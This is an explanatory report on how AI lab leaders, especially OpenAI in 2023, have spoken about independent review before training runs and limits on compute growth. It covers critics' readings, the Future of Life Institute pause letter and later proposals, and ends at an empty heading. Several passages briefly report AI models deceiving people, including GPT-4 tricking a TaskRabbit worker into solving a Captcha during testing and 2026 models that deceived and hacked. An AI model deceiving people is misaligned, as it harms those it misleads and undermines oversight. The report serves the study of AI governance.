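# AI Lab Leaders' Statements on Independent Review of Large Training Runs, and How They Have Been Read

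## Training runs, compute and outside review

A few companies train the most capable AI models, each through one or more very large computations called training runs. In an independent review, people the company does not employ examine its models, plans or practices. Most of this review happens shortly before a model is released to the public. In February 2023 OpenAI raised the possibility of review before training begins, and company leaders have since made, amended and sometimes withdrawn many statements on the subject. Supporters and critics disagree about how much those statements commit anyone to do.

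Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable AI models of the day, or models close to them. Three come up constantly in this debate: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which makes Gemini.

The reviewers are smaller and less well known. METR is a nonprofit that measures what models can do and reviews developers' own risk assessments. It takes no payment for risk assessment, though companies give it model access and free usage. Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models deceive the people who use or oversee them. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test frontier models before release, with the developers' cooperation.

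### Training runs and compute

A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. A training run is one continuous computation that sets or changes the weights, using either data or rewards. Developers usually carry out several runs to make a product.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and the training program adjusts the weights whenever the model gets something wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international panel of experts, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

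A reinforcement learning (RL) run starts from an existing model. The developer gives the model tasks, such as solving a math problem with a checkable answer or writing code, and the training program changes the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. A company can pause an RL run without interrupting pretraining. OpenAI did so in August 2026, when it paused its largest planned frontier RL run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

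It therefore matters which kind of "training" a company's promise covers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent improvements have come increasingly from the stages after pretraining, and from extra computation when models are used, rather than from making models larger. A promise limited to pretraining would miss a growing part of what makes new models more capable.

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, its leading model of March 2023. One processor performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 665 years to do this, and ten thousand of them running without interruption or waste would need 24 days. Epoch AI essentially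 multiplied the number of chips by the speed each one achieved and the number of seconds they ran, and it classes the result as low-precision.

Compute appeals to policymakers because a developer can calculate it before a training run, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. It is also a rough but useful proxy for capability. Legislators therefore set a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act for identifying models that pose "systemic risks", as Epoch AI notes, and GPT-4 was trained with about twice that much compute.

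Outsiders have a harder time checking how much compute a training run used. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It gave no estimate for o1 and o3, two OpenAI models that work through problems in written steps. A limit or trigger set in FLOP depends heavily on the developer's own count, unless someone else can see the records.

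### Four moments of review

An outsider can examine a model before training starts, during training, before the company's own staff put it to use, or before release.

Before training there is no model to test, so a reviewer has to rely on plans, forecasts, security arrangements and the record of the previous model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic procedure. Its co-authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The developer tests weaker models, both from earlier runs and from small experiments leading up to the new one. It looks for early signs of dangerous abilities and tries to forecast what the planned run will produce. If the results are worrying enough, it delays the run, changes the data or the training method, or trains a smaller model. The paper adds that in a mature system, a risky run "could require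 approval from an external model auditor or regulator".

Later proposals say more about what the reviewer would actually read. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) the file consists of evidence about expected capabilities and risks, details of information security, and plans for testing. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) includes a "Pre-Systems Card", in which a developer would disclose its planned tests and risk management before development begins. (A system card is the report that companies often publish alongside a finished model.)

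The forecast is the weak part of any such file. Shevlane and colleagues themselves observed that frontier models often have abilities their developers did not foresee. A reviewer at this stage can catch poor preparation, such as weak security or the lack of a plan for what to do if a test goes badly. The reviewer can also check how accurate the developer's last forecast was, which is probably the closest thing to hard evidence available. Neither check establishes that a model that does not yet exist will be harmless.

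One way to organise the material is as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or training run is acceptably safe. AISI lists its parts as a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, mostly for things about to enter service, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) accordingly defines one as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AISI's wider definition covers safety within "a particular training or deployment context". Only under the wider definition could a developer owe anyone a safety case before a training run starts.

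During training, developers save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, which an outside reviewer with access could test. Under the approval scheme in *Certified Safe* (2024), monitors would compare the checkpoints with the forecasts in the developer's application and confirm that the run matched its declared scale and data. If the model far exceeded the forecast, the developer would have to revise its predictions and tighten security. Because bad forecasts would slow the developer down, it would have a reason to make accurate ones.

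Such monitoring requires records that companies rarely disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that would draw on samples of training logs, compute allocation records, minutes of governance decisions and interviews with staff. Ordinary users cannot observe a training run in progress, and the paper found that most evaluators had only the same access as of December 2025.

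Staff at AI companies normally start using a new model weeks or months before the public can, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Their example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking-related abilities, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues for reviewing a model before this internal use begins. A powerful AI model can do harm without ever going on sale, so testing before sale suits it less well than it suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the buyer. Thieves can steal the weights, employees can misuse the model, or the model may pursue unintended goals while it works inside the company. METR therefore asked developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities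 before widespread internal use. A reviewer at this point could test the finished model and check who has access to it, what it has permission to do, how closely staff monitor it and how well the company guards the weights.

METR has since tried something close to this. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR staff access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and shared confidential information about how the companies used and monitored AI. The models were already in use by then, so the review came later than METR had wanted testing to happen. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact confidential information about themselves, or withdraw without public notice before approving what METR could disclose.

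Before release, the reviewer can test the model more or less as customers will get it, try to break its safeguards and check the developer's claims about it. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by the British and American institutes that found safety problems, which the developers addressed before release.

The usual complaint about outside review is that evaluators get too little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model but got four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

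A late review also leaves less to decide, because the company has already paid for the training and the weights exist. METR points out that withdrawing a model from public use ends the danger from malicious customers but not the danger of theft, which lasts as long as the company holds the weights. Reviewers get better evidence the longer they wait, but the company loses more money if it stops later.

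### How far a statement binds

Executives discuss review in essays, interviews, company policies and joint declarations, but only some of these statements create an obligation. The table lists the kinds of statement from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of statement | What the company has done | Who can hold it to its word |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Said that review would be desirable | Nobody |
| Stated intention | Said that it plans to seek review | Nobody, though critics can ask what became of the plan |
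| Unilateral pledge | Promised publicly to do something, usually under a stated condition | The company itself, under whatever pressure staff, customers and the press can apply |
| Joint pledge | Made the same promise as other companies, often with a government present | The other signatories as well, though without legal force |
| Contract | Signed terms with a reviewer | The other party, in court if necessary |
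| Law | Come under a duty that a legislature has imposed | A regulator or a court |

The exact verb can change which row a statement belongs in. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve companies. xAI's policy described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which is barely an intention. Meta made a pledge when it wrote "we will stop development" of any model assessed to have reached its critical risk threshold if the company could not mitigate the risk. As of December 2025, METR counted conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies.

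A statement lower in the table is not always more useful to the public. Contracts can bind the parties tightly, but Brundage and colleagues found that developers typically admit evaluators under individual, confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public seldom see. Laws may require little. After six AI companies signed a voluntary White House document in September 2026, NPR reported that no law yet required third-party evaluation and that the EU's AI Act only recommended it.

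A promise can also gain legal force after a company has made it. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with their own safety frameworks. This gives developers a reason to be careful about which document a promise goes into. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices align with legal requirements in California and the EU, while its separate Preparedness Framework also contains practices that, in OpenAI's words, "go beyond current legal requirements". A promise that appears only among those additional practices seems to remain voluntary. The risk processes in the *Frontier Governance Framework* also apply to models that OpenAI has already deployed to outsiders or, in some cases, to its own staff, which happens after the decision to start a training run.

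Firm wording can still demand very little in practice. Five questions help to establish what a commitment amounts to:

1. What triggers it? A date or a quantity of compute is fairly easy to recognise. "When the risks become serious" is not, and a company can hold that view of the risks indefinitely.
2. Who decides that the trigger has been reached? Meta's promise applied to a model "assessed" to have crossed a threshold, and that phrase alone leaves open who does the assessing. If the developer does, it is ruling on its own obligation.
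3. What does it cost the company? Postponing a run may leave expensive chips idle and disappoint investors. Shevlane and colleagues advised developers to prepare for this by lining up other work for the chips and by not promising customers or investors a particular model on a particular date. A company that has done neither will find its own pledge much harder to keep.
4. Who can check it? An outsider who sees only the released product cannot tell whether a review took place before training, or whether a run stayed within a limit.
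5. What follows a breach? For a voluntary commitment the usual answer is bad publicity, which requires that somebody finds out. A company that had walked out of METR's 2026 exercise partway through might have escaped even that.

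## OpenAI's February 2023 statement and the call to act on it

OpenAI raised the idea of review before training in "Planning for AGI and beyond", a post that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote for the company's website in February 2023. The post defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Much of it explains why OpenAI meant to keep releasing stronger models. Altman argued that people and governments would adapt more easily to a series of small steps than to one large one. A single paragraph deals with outside checks on companies like OpenAI.

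### The governance paragraph

The paragraph has six parts, which differ in how much they commit OpenAI to do.

| Subject | OpenAI's words | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Audits before release | "important that efforts like ours submit to independent audits before releasing new systems" | Opinion |
| Detail about audits | "we will talk about this in more detail later this year" | Promise |
| Review before training | "it may be important to get independent review before starting to train future systems" | Opinion, postponed to "some point" |
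| Compute | "agree to limit the rate of growth of compute" | Opinion, postponed in the same way |
| Stopping a run | "public standards about when an AGI effort should stop a training run" are important | Opinion |
| Government knowledge | important that "major world governments have insight about training runs above a certain scale" | Opinion |

The only promise is a promise to talk.

Among the opinions, the one on audits comes closest to binding OpenAI, because "efforts like ours" plainly includes it. A company that calls audits important should explain itself if it then releases a model without one. OpenAI was a few weeks from releasing GPT-4 at the time and had already brought in outsiders to test it. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up* reports that more than 50 experts from various fields took part. The Financial Times (2023)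 reported that each of them spent 10 to 40 hours testing the model over several months, and that most of those it interviewed earned about $100 an hour. OpenAI used their findings to retrain the model. The testing was useful, but the testers reported to OpenAI, whereas an auditor normally checks a company's claims on behalf of somebody else.

The clause on review before training binds nobody, and it is too vague for a critic ever to show that OpenAI had broken it. OpenAI did not say what would trigger a review. "At some point" could mean the next model or one twenty years away, and "may" leaves open that the point never comes. OpenAI also did not name a reviewer, say whether a reviewer could refuse permission or only give advice, or say who would decide that the time had come. In practice, that leaves the decision with whoever is about to start training.

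The clause also came too late for GPT-4. OpenAI had finished training it more than six months before its March 2023 release, Altman said at an event covered in Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023). GPT-4's successor was the first OpenAI flagship that anyone could have reviewed before training.

No company could carry out the compute clause alone, since it calls for an agreement among "the most advanced efforts". The agreement would also limit only the rate of growth, so developers who agreed to no more than double their compute each year could still be using about a thousand times as much after ten years. OpenAI did not suggest a figure for the limit. In September 2026, the head of Anthropic was still proposing that companies agree on limits to the pace of progress.

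Altman soon seemed to expect less from making models larger. In April 2023, Fortune quoted him as saying that the era of "giant models" was ending and that "we'll make them better in other ways" (Meyer, 2023). Model size and compute are different quantities, but larger models generally take more compute to train. If Altman was right, a limit on compute would have restrained developers less than his February post implied.

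OpenAI did not say who should write the standards for stopping a run, or how large a run had to be before governments ought to know about it. It also asked only that governments have "insight" into large runs, which would not give them power over those runs. Still, OpenAI could have acted on this part of the statement without waiting for its rivals, by telling a government what it was about to train.

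Elsewhere in the post OpenAI went slightly further. It pledged that if the harms of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits, it "would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment", though OpenAI alone would judge when that had happened. Altman also wrote that coordination among developers "to slow down at critical junctures will likely be important", but he did not say what would count as a critical juncture.

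### The promised detail on audits

OpenAI had until the end of December 2023 to discuss audits in more detail, and it published three documents where it might have done so.

In July, OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* announced voluntary commitments that the White House had coordinated. The commitments deal with red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. In the September text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies promise to develop a testing regime for major public releases, "including drawing on independent domain experts". So outsiders would take part in tests that the company designs, which is different from auditing the company or reviewing a model before training.

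In an October update for the British government's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) described its progress on the July commitments and its plans for a new framework on severe risks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, linked back to the February post and gave some detail. OpenAI would keep a scorecard of each model's risk in four areas: hacking; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; and autonomous action. Qualified, independent third parties would audit the scorecard, either by reproducing the results or by checking the methods. The audits would take place at intervals chosen by the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI staff, or when OpenAI asked for them.

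OpenAI therefore kept its promise to say more, though it gave little detail. It explained what the auditors would examine and roughly how, but did not name an auditor or set out any outside review before training. The February post had called for audits "before releasing new systems", but an internal group can set the audit schedule as it likes, which does not guarantee an audit before any particular release.

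The framework went further toward meeting the clause about standards for stopping a run. OpenAI wrote that it would release only models whose risk, after safeguards, it scored "medium" or below, and would continue developing only those it scored "high" or below. Development of a model that remained at "critical" in any area would have to pause. Few companies had a published rule for when to stop at the time. But OpenAI set the thresholds and scored the models itself, and it described its estimates of the risk levels as speculative. The February post presumably meant standards that would apply to other developers too. In September 2026 OpenAI was still asking governments to establish "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop".

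Outside testing before release did grow. OpenAI's later *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* reports that more than 100 external testers worked on GPT-4o, the company's flagship model of 2024. They had several months' access to versions from different stages of training. The report also lists the American and British government institutes, METR and Apollo Research among OpenAI's outside assessors. Testing a half-trained model goes some way towards what the February post described, but it takes place after the training run has begun.

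### Alexander on being careful later

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has long written about AI risk, gave the most thorough early reply in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He asks readers to imagine that ExxonMobil publishes an excellent statement on climate change after listening at length to leading environmentalists. The company promises to do everything they recommend once climate change becomes a real threat.

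An environmentalist might feel grateful at first, then wonder whether climate change becomes a threat at one obvious moment, whether that moment has already passed, and why the oil company plans to keep drilling until it arrives. Even if the executives were sincere, she might suspect that people who make their money from oil would keep waiting for a final proof that never came. Alexander felt much the same about OpenAI, which had neither apologised for its past conduct nor planned to change its present conduct, but promised to behave well from a date it would choose.

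Alexander concedes that OpenAI has a better excuse than ExxonMobil. Every half degree of warming does some harm, whereas AI may do little until it reaches a certain level of ability. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, hurt nobody. But alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, need years to solve their problem, and even harmless advances leave them less time before dangerous systems arrive. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had recently moved their date for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from about 2043 to 2031. Alexander considers this something of an overreaction, but taken at face value, the new date left researchers eight years instead of twenty.

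OpenAI's published defence was that gradual release gives society time to adapt. Alexander replies that a company with this aim would wait after each release until people had adjusted to the model and researchers had learned what they could. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

So he tries to build a better case on OpenAI's behalf. He has not asked the company, and offers three arguments as guesses at what its staff might believe.

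He calls one of them the race argument. Alignment research becomes more useful as models become stronger. Someone who studied factory robot arms in the 1970s, for example, would have learned nothing about controlling a superintelligence. Suppose the careful companies are two years ahead of the careless ones, a lead they can give up only once. If they slow down today, researchers get two extra years to stop chatbots from saying bad words. Two extra years with nearly dangerous systems would be worth far more, so on this argument the careful companies should hurry now and slow down just before dangerous systems arrive.

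The compute argument concerns how suddenly AI might improve. Alexander imagines a system somewhat smarter than any human, with an IQ of 200, and a later one with an IQ of 1000. Humanity would want as long as possible between the two, because researchers could learn from studying the weaker system and it might be willing to help. If researchers had already found most of the efficient training methods by then, building the stronger system would require vastly more hardware, which is slow to buy and hard to hide. If many improvements remained undiscovered, the weaker system might find them and leap ahead unnoticed. On this view, rapid research now makes a sudden leap less likely later. This would also explain why OpenAI wanted to limit compute later, since such a limit works best when developers have little left to gain from better methods.

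The fire alarm argument is that sooner or later an AI system will do something frightening but limited, such as killing a few people with a drone, and governments and companies will finally respond. It would be better for this to happen five years before the most dangerous systems arrive than five months before. Faster progress today might lengthen that gap, for the reasons given in the other two arguments.

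All three arguments are for using up time now to have more later, and Alexander doubts that this works. He answers the race argument by pointing out that nobody had kept a lead. DeepMind thought it had one until OpenAI caught up, and Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months. He writes that the hurry had "just moved everyone forward together".

Alexander also reports that the alignment researchers he knew already had plenty to do and wanted to understand existing models before the next ones came out. One of them said that the case for speeding up had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did. This weakens the compute argument too, because it also assumes that time with later systems is worth much more than time with present ones. Alexander does not address that argument's technical premise,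 though, and the researchers' workload is irrelevant if undiscovered methods do make a sudden leap more likely.

A government frightened by the fire alarm may still ignore it or make matters worse. Whichever argument a company prefers, it will have to become cautious just when its products are most valuable. This last objection applies directly to the clause about review before training, because OpenAI had not said when it would begin to restrain itself, and its reasons for delay would only grow.

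Alexander still thinks people should thank OpenAI, offer to help turn its words into reality and "do our best to hold them to it". He wants the company to write down in advance what would trigger each commitment and what it would then do. His example is a clause in OpenAI's Charter, an older statement of principles, under which the company would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first and would help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander asks who would calculate the odds, define AGI and judge the rival's values. He also set himself a public reminder for 1 March 2024 to check whether the statement had led to anything.

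Unlike the Charter clause, which has a debatable trigger, the clause on review before training has no trigger at all. Alexander was still fairly hopeful about that part of the post. He guessed that it might refer to ARC Evals (later METR), then a new project to test the safety of models.

### A cynical reading and a reader of the draft

Alexander also passes on a harsher view from the writer Brian Chau, that the warnings are advertising. On this view, nobody believes a company that calls itself exciting and innovative, because it sounds boastful, but a company that warns its products might take over the world sounds humble, and everybody concludes that the products must be exciting.

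Alexander could not decide whether this was too cynical. OpenAI had talked about safety since its founding in 2015, well before it had a famous product. But he blamed the company for starting the race that safety-minded people had most wanted to avoid. He had also just watched the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose likeable founder published well-written statements about doing good while the company committed fraud.

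Chau's theory explains the warnings better than the support for audits. Talk of superintelligence may well attract customers, but few of them choose a chatbot because its maker favours independent audits, and publishing that opinion gives the company's critics something to quote. The theory also has little bearing on what the post committed OpenAI to do, because the review clause binds the company to little whether or not Altman was sincere.

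Altman sought criticism of a draft from Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic unless researchers make much more progress on alignment. Soares later published his remarks as *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, alongside the draft and the final text, and added blunter versions where he felt Altman had missed the point.

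In the draft that Soares commented on, Altman wrote that the balance of benefits and harms could shift "at some point", in which case OpenAI would significantly change its plans. Soares told him that this was too vague to understand and asked him to spell it out. In the final version Altman added that OpenAI would change its plans "around continuous deployment", which made the sentence clearer mainly by narrowing the commitment. Soares also objected that work on AI's abilities had run far ahead of work on alignment, and the published text has a new sentence saying that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase.

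Soares published no comments on the paragraph about audits and review, but his general verdict covers it well enough. He cheered the passages about caution but explained that this did not mean he believed them. In his view, OpenAI was "not on track to live up to the admirable phrases in this post", and he wrote that "the actions are what ultimately matter, not the words". He thought coordinated slowing at critical junctures sounded good in principle, but the only plan he had heard was to keep releasing models and hope to learn something.

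Soares and Alexander therefore disagreed more about how to treat OpenAI than about OpenAI itself. Alexander thought praise and pressure together might get OpenAI to make its vague statements firm. Soares had already tried this in private, with modest results. But the post had at least put OpenAI's words on the record, and other people soon used them.

### "That point is now"

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to keep powerful technologies from causing extreme harm, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out. It quoted OpenAI's full sentence about review and compute and replied: "We agree. That point is now."

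The Future of Life Institute's open letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include every important developer. If the companies could not arrange one quickly, governments should impose it. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit how developers followed them. The rules should ensure that systems complying with them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue, and the institute wanted more work on making existing systems accurate, transparent and reliable.

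The signatories included OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most respected scientists in the field. Bengio's institute, Mila, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures.

The institute supplied much of what OpenAI had left out, including a date, a threshold and a way to proceed if the companies refused. It also asked for more. OpenAI had suggested that somebody might review a training run before it began, and that compute might grow more slowly. The institute wanted no large runs at all until the rules for reviewing them existed, so one could consistently agree that the time for review had come and still oppose the pause. It justified this by arguing that planning and management adequate to the risks were "not happening", while companies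 raced to build systems that even their creators could not understand or control.

Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered objections. One was how anyone would know whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4" before training it. The institute replied that most researchers accepted the total computation in a training run as a good proxy, so the pause could apply to runs above some threshold of compute. This was reasonable, but OpenAI had not published GPT-4's compute, so an inspector would have needed the company's help even to find out what the threshold was.

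The institute answered the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. But it also admitted that the rules and institutions it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" to build, so a pause too short for others to catch up would also have been too short for most of the work. The institute replied that a pause could "channel the political will" for the rest, and pointed out that UNESCO had already cited the letter in urging governments to adopt ethical principles for AI. The letter called for a pause of "at least" six months, so the pause could have gone on for longer, but then the reassurance about catching up would no longer have held.

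A threshold set at GPT-4 would have constrained OpenAI most, since rivals with weaker models could have kept training until they caught up. Anyone who accepted the race argument would have seen this as wasting the leader's advantage too early. But the institute believed that the companies would like a pause and kept going only because they feared each other, in which case a joint commitment would relieve them all. It also had a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA, in which scientists splice genes from different organisms. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed on rules that let the research resume, and biotechnology prospered.

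Comparing the AI companies to the biologists makes the companies look a little better than they should. The biologists were mostly academics, who lost papers and prizes by delaying their work, while a company that paused in 2023 had to answer to investors.

### Altman's answer and what followed

Altman replied on 13 April, by video link to an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He agreed with "parts of the thrust", according to Fox News, but did not think the letter was the right way to address the issue. His main complaint, quoted by Digital Trends, was that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause".

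The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) sets out Altman's two specific objections to the letter. An earlier version had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, but Altman said it was not and would not be "for some time". He also objected that the institute had entirely left out the other things OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4, which "have all sorts of safety issues that are important to address". The Decoder took him to mean plugins, which connected the model to the internet and let it run computer code.

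The point about plugins was a good one. A pause on training larger models would still have let OpenAI make an existing model considerably more capable, and some of GPT-4's outside testers had told the Financial Times that they worried about this. But the objection is at least as good a reason for a broader pause as for no pause. Altman proposed no other kind of pause, and when asked about an invitation to act on his own sentence, he did not say when "some point" would be.

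In May, Altman told a Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to begin training GPT-5 within the next six months, and in June he said the company was "nowhere close to it" and mentioned safety audits, as The Decoder recorded. Six months from the hearing ran to mid-November, well after the institute's minimum pause would have ended in September. By Altman's account, then, OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 during the pause anyway, so a public commitment to pause would have changed little about its plans for that model.

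But the chief executive had described a plan, which OpenAI remained free to change. In February, Morgan Stanley had used Nvidia's chip sales figures to argue that GPT-5 was already being trained. The chief executive denied that training had begun, but no third party had access to the records to confirm this. Other developers had made no similar statement. Google was working on Gemini, which The Decoder expected to become its most powerful system later that year. The institute had asked for a joint and verifiable pause, but OpenAI had postponed GPT-5 on its own, and outsiders could not verify the postponement.

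No general pause followed. In June Musk admitted, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" (Fortune, 2023). He had wanted to put his opinion on the record. If a leading signatory did not expect a pause, it is hard to blame the companies for treating the letter as a protest, though a protest can change what people discuss even when nobody grants its demand.

Altman did sign the next prominent statement. On 30 May he joined other executives and scientists in declaring that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, compared it with the pause letter of two months earlier. The one-sentence extinction statement contained no request for companies to stop training runs or accept independent review, so a chief executive could sign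 it and carry on as before.

### Whether a pause made sense in 2023

By September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was himself arguing for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that Anthropic and its rivals slow the growth of their models' abilities, with outside evaluators working inside the companies. He still disagreed with the earlier letter, writing that the idea of pausing had "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world by themselves and were incapable of significant deception, cheating or hacking. Studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would, in his view, have been like doing experiments on bacteria to understand human psychology.

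This is nearly the same race argument that Alexander had reconstructed three and a half years before, with bacteria as the example instead of robot arms. It holds that labs should move quickly while models are too weak to teach researchers anything, and slow down once they are strong enough to be worth studying. Amodei thought it was time to slow down. He has a fair point about the models, because researchers in 2026 could examine systems that actually deceived people and broke into computers, and findings about GPT-4 might not have applied to them.

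Yet some people in 2023 had an answer to his question. Soares had told Altman that if progress in capabilities stopped at once, there would be "many years' worth of alignment work" to catch up on. He had in mind research into how models work internally, which does not require a model that can hack anything. The researchers who spoke to Alexander said they had plenty to do with existing models, and one of them thought the case for speeding up was out of date. These are the views of a few people, most of them anonymous, and scientists usually say they have more work to do, but these are the people who would have used the extra time.

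Amodei wrote that "significant" deception was beyond those models. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute had cited a case from OpenAI's own testing in which GPT-4 tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a Captcha, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The testers had prompted the model, and the deception was trivial beside the incidents of 2026. The case does not refute Amodei, but it does suggest that there was something to study.

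A larger difficulty is that the letter was only partly about experiments on models. The Future of Life Institute wanted developers to use the pause to agree on shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Alongside the pause, it called for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing hardware, liability for harm, and a proper system of auditing and certification. Such institutions take years to build, and work on them can start before dangerous models exist. In 2026 Amodei himself called for common standards and for outsiders to check that companies followed them. An auditing profession that had begun work in 2023 would have helped with those checks.

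The better objection to the letter is that six months was too short, as the institute partly admitted. Amodei thought that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger in 2026, and he wanted that time shortly before models reached critical levels of ability. A six-month pause in 2023 would have delayed those levels by six months at most, and perhaps by less if developers had kept buying chips and improving their methods. Its value would have depended on what governments and companies built during it, and their record in the months after the letter gives little reason for confidence.

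Amodei also gives a reason for slowing down that does not depend on how powerful the models are. He writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and that public deliberation takes time. The institute made the same argument in 2023, when it wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". His comparison with bacteria does not affect this argument, which was as good in 2023 as in 2026.

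## Limits on compute growth: what was said and what was built

In February 2023, OpenAI raised the idea of review before training and, in the same sentence, suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit the growth of their compute. It did not explain how. The developers would have to settle what counts as compute, over what period it may grow and who reports the figures. If they settled any of these carelessly, a developer could comply with the agreement while increasing its compute much faster than the others expected.

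### How a growth limit would work

OpenAI referred to compute "used for creating new models", which seems to exclude the compute that serves customers. The phrase could mean the compute used for the largest single training run, for all the runs behind one product, or for all of a company's research, including failed experiments. If only the largest run counted, a developer could keep its pretraining within the limit and use its extra chips for reinforcement learning.

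In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, sets out stricter counting rules for a scheme of his own. He counts every computation that could have changed the finished model's output, including data preparation, pretraining and any later training. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, the small model's total includes the compute that went into the large one. Aguirre leaves out trial models that a human has looked at and discarded, so a company with plenty of hardware could train fifty models, keep the best and report only the compute used for that one.

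The period over which growth is measured matters because developers do not release flagship models on a fixed schedule. If an agreement let developers at most double their compute each year, a company that waited two years between models might claim the right to quadruple. The parties would also have to choose between a shared growth rate and a shared ceiling that rises over time. If the leader has four times its rival's compute and both double every year, the leader keeps its fourfold advantage, whereas under a rising ceiling the rival can catch up. OpenAI wrote of limiting the "rate of growth", which would have favored whoever was ahead.

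Aguirre proposes that developers report to a government body every quarter on any model above 10²⁵ FLOP. At first they could submit good-faith estimates. Later, the chips would produce cryptographic proof of how much calculation they had done. Similar hardware could also enforce a limit. A regulator could license a chip for a certain amount of calculation, after which the chip would need new permission to continue.

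Without such machinery, outsiders would struggle to detect a breach. Epoch AI's estimates of compute from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is more than a year's growth under a limit that lets compute double annually. Anyone relying on that method could easily mistake a developer that broke the limit for one that complied, or the reverse.

Aguirre himself wants governments to set a fixed ceiling, prohibiting any model that took more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train, and to limit how fast a model can run. He hopes to prevent superintelligence until countries agree that it is safe to raise the ceiling. A growth limit has a more modest purpose, since it delays larger training runs but eventually permits any amount of compute. A developer starting from 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly GPT-4's level, would reach Aguirre's ceiling in a little over five and a half years if it doubled its compute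 every year, and in under two and a half if it multiplied its compute by five.

### A worked example

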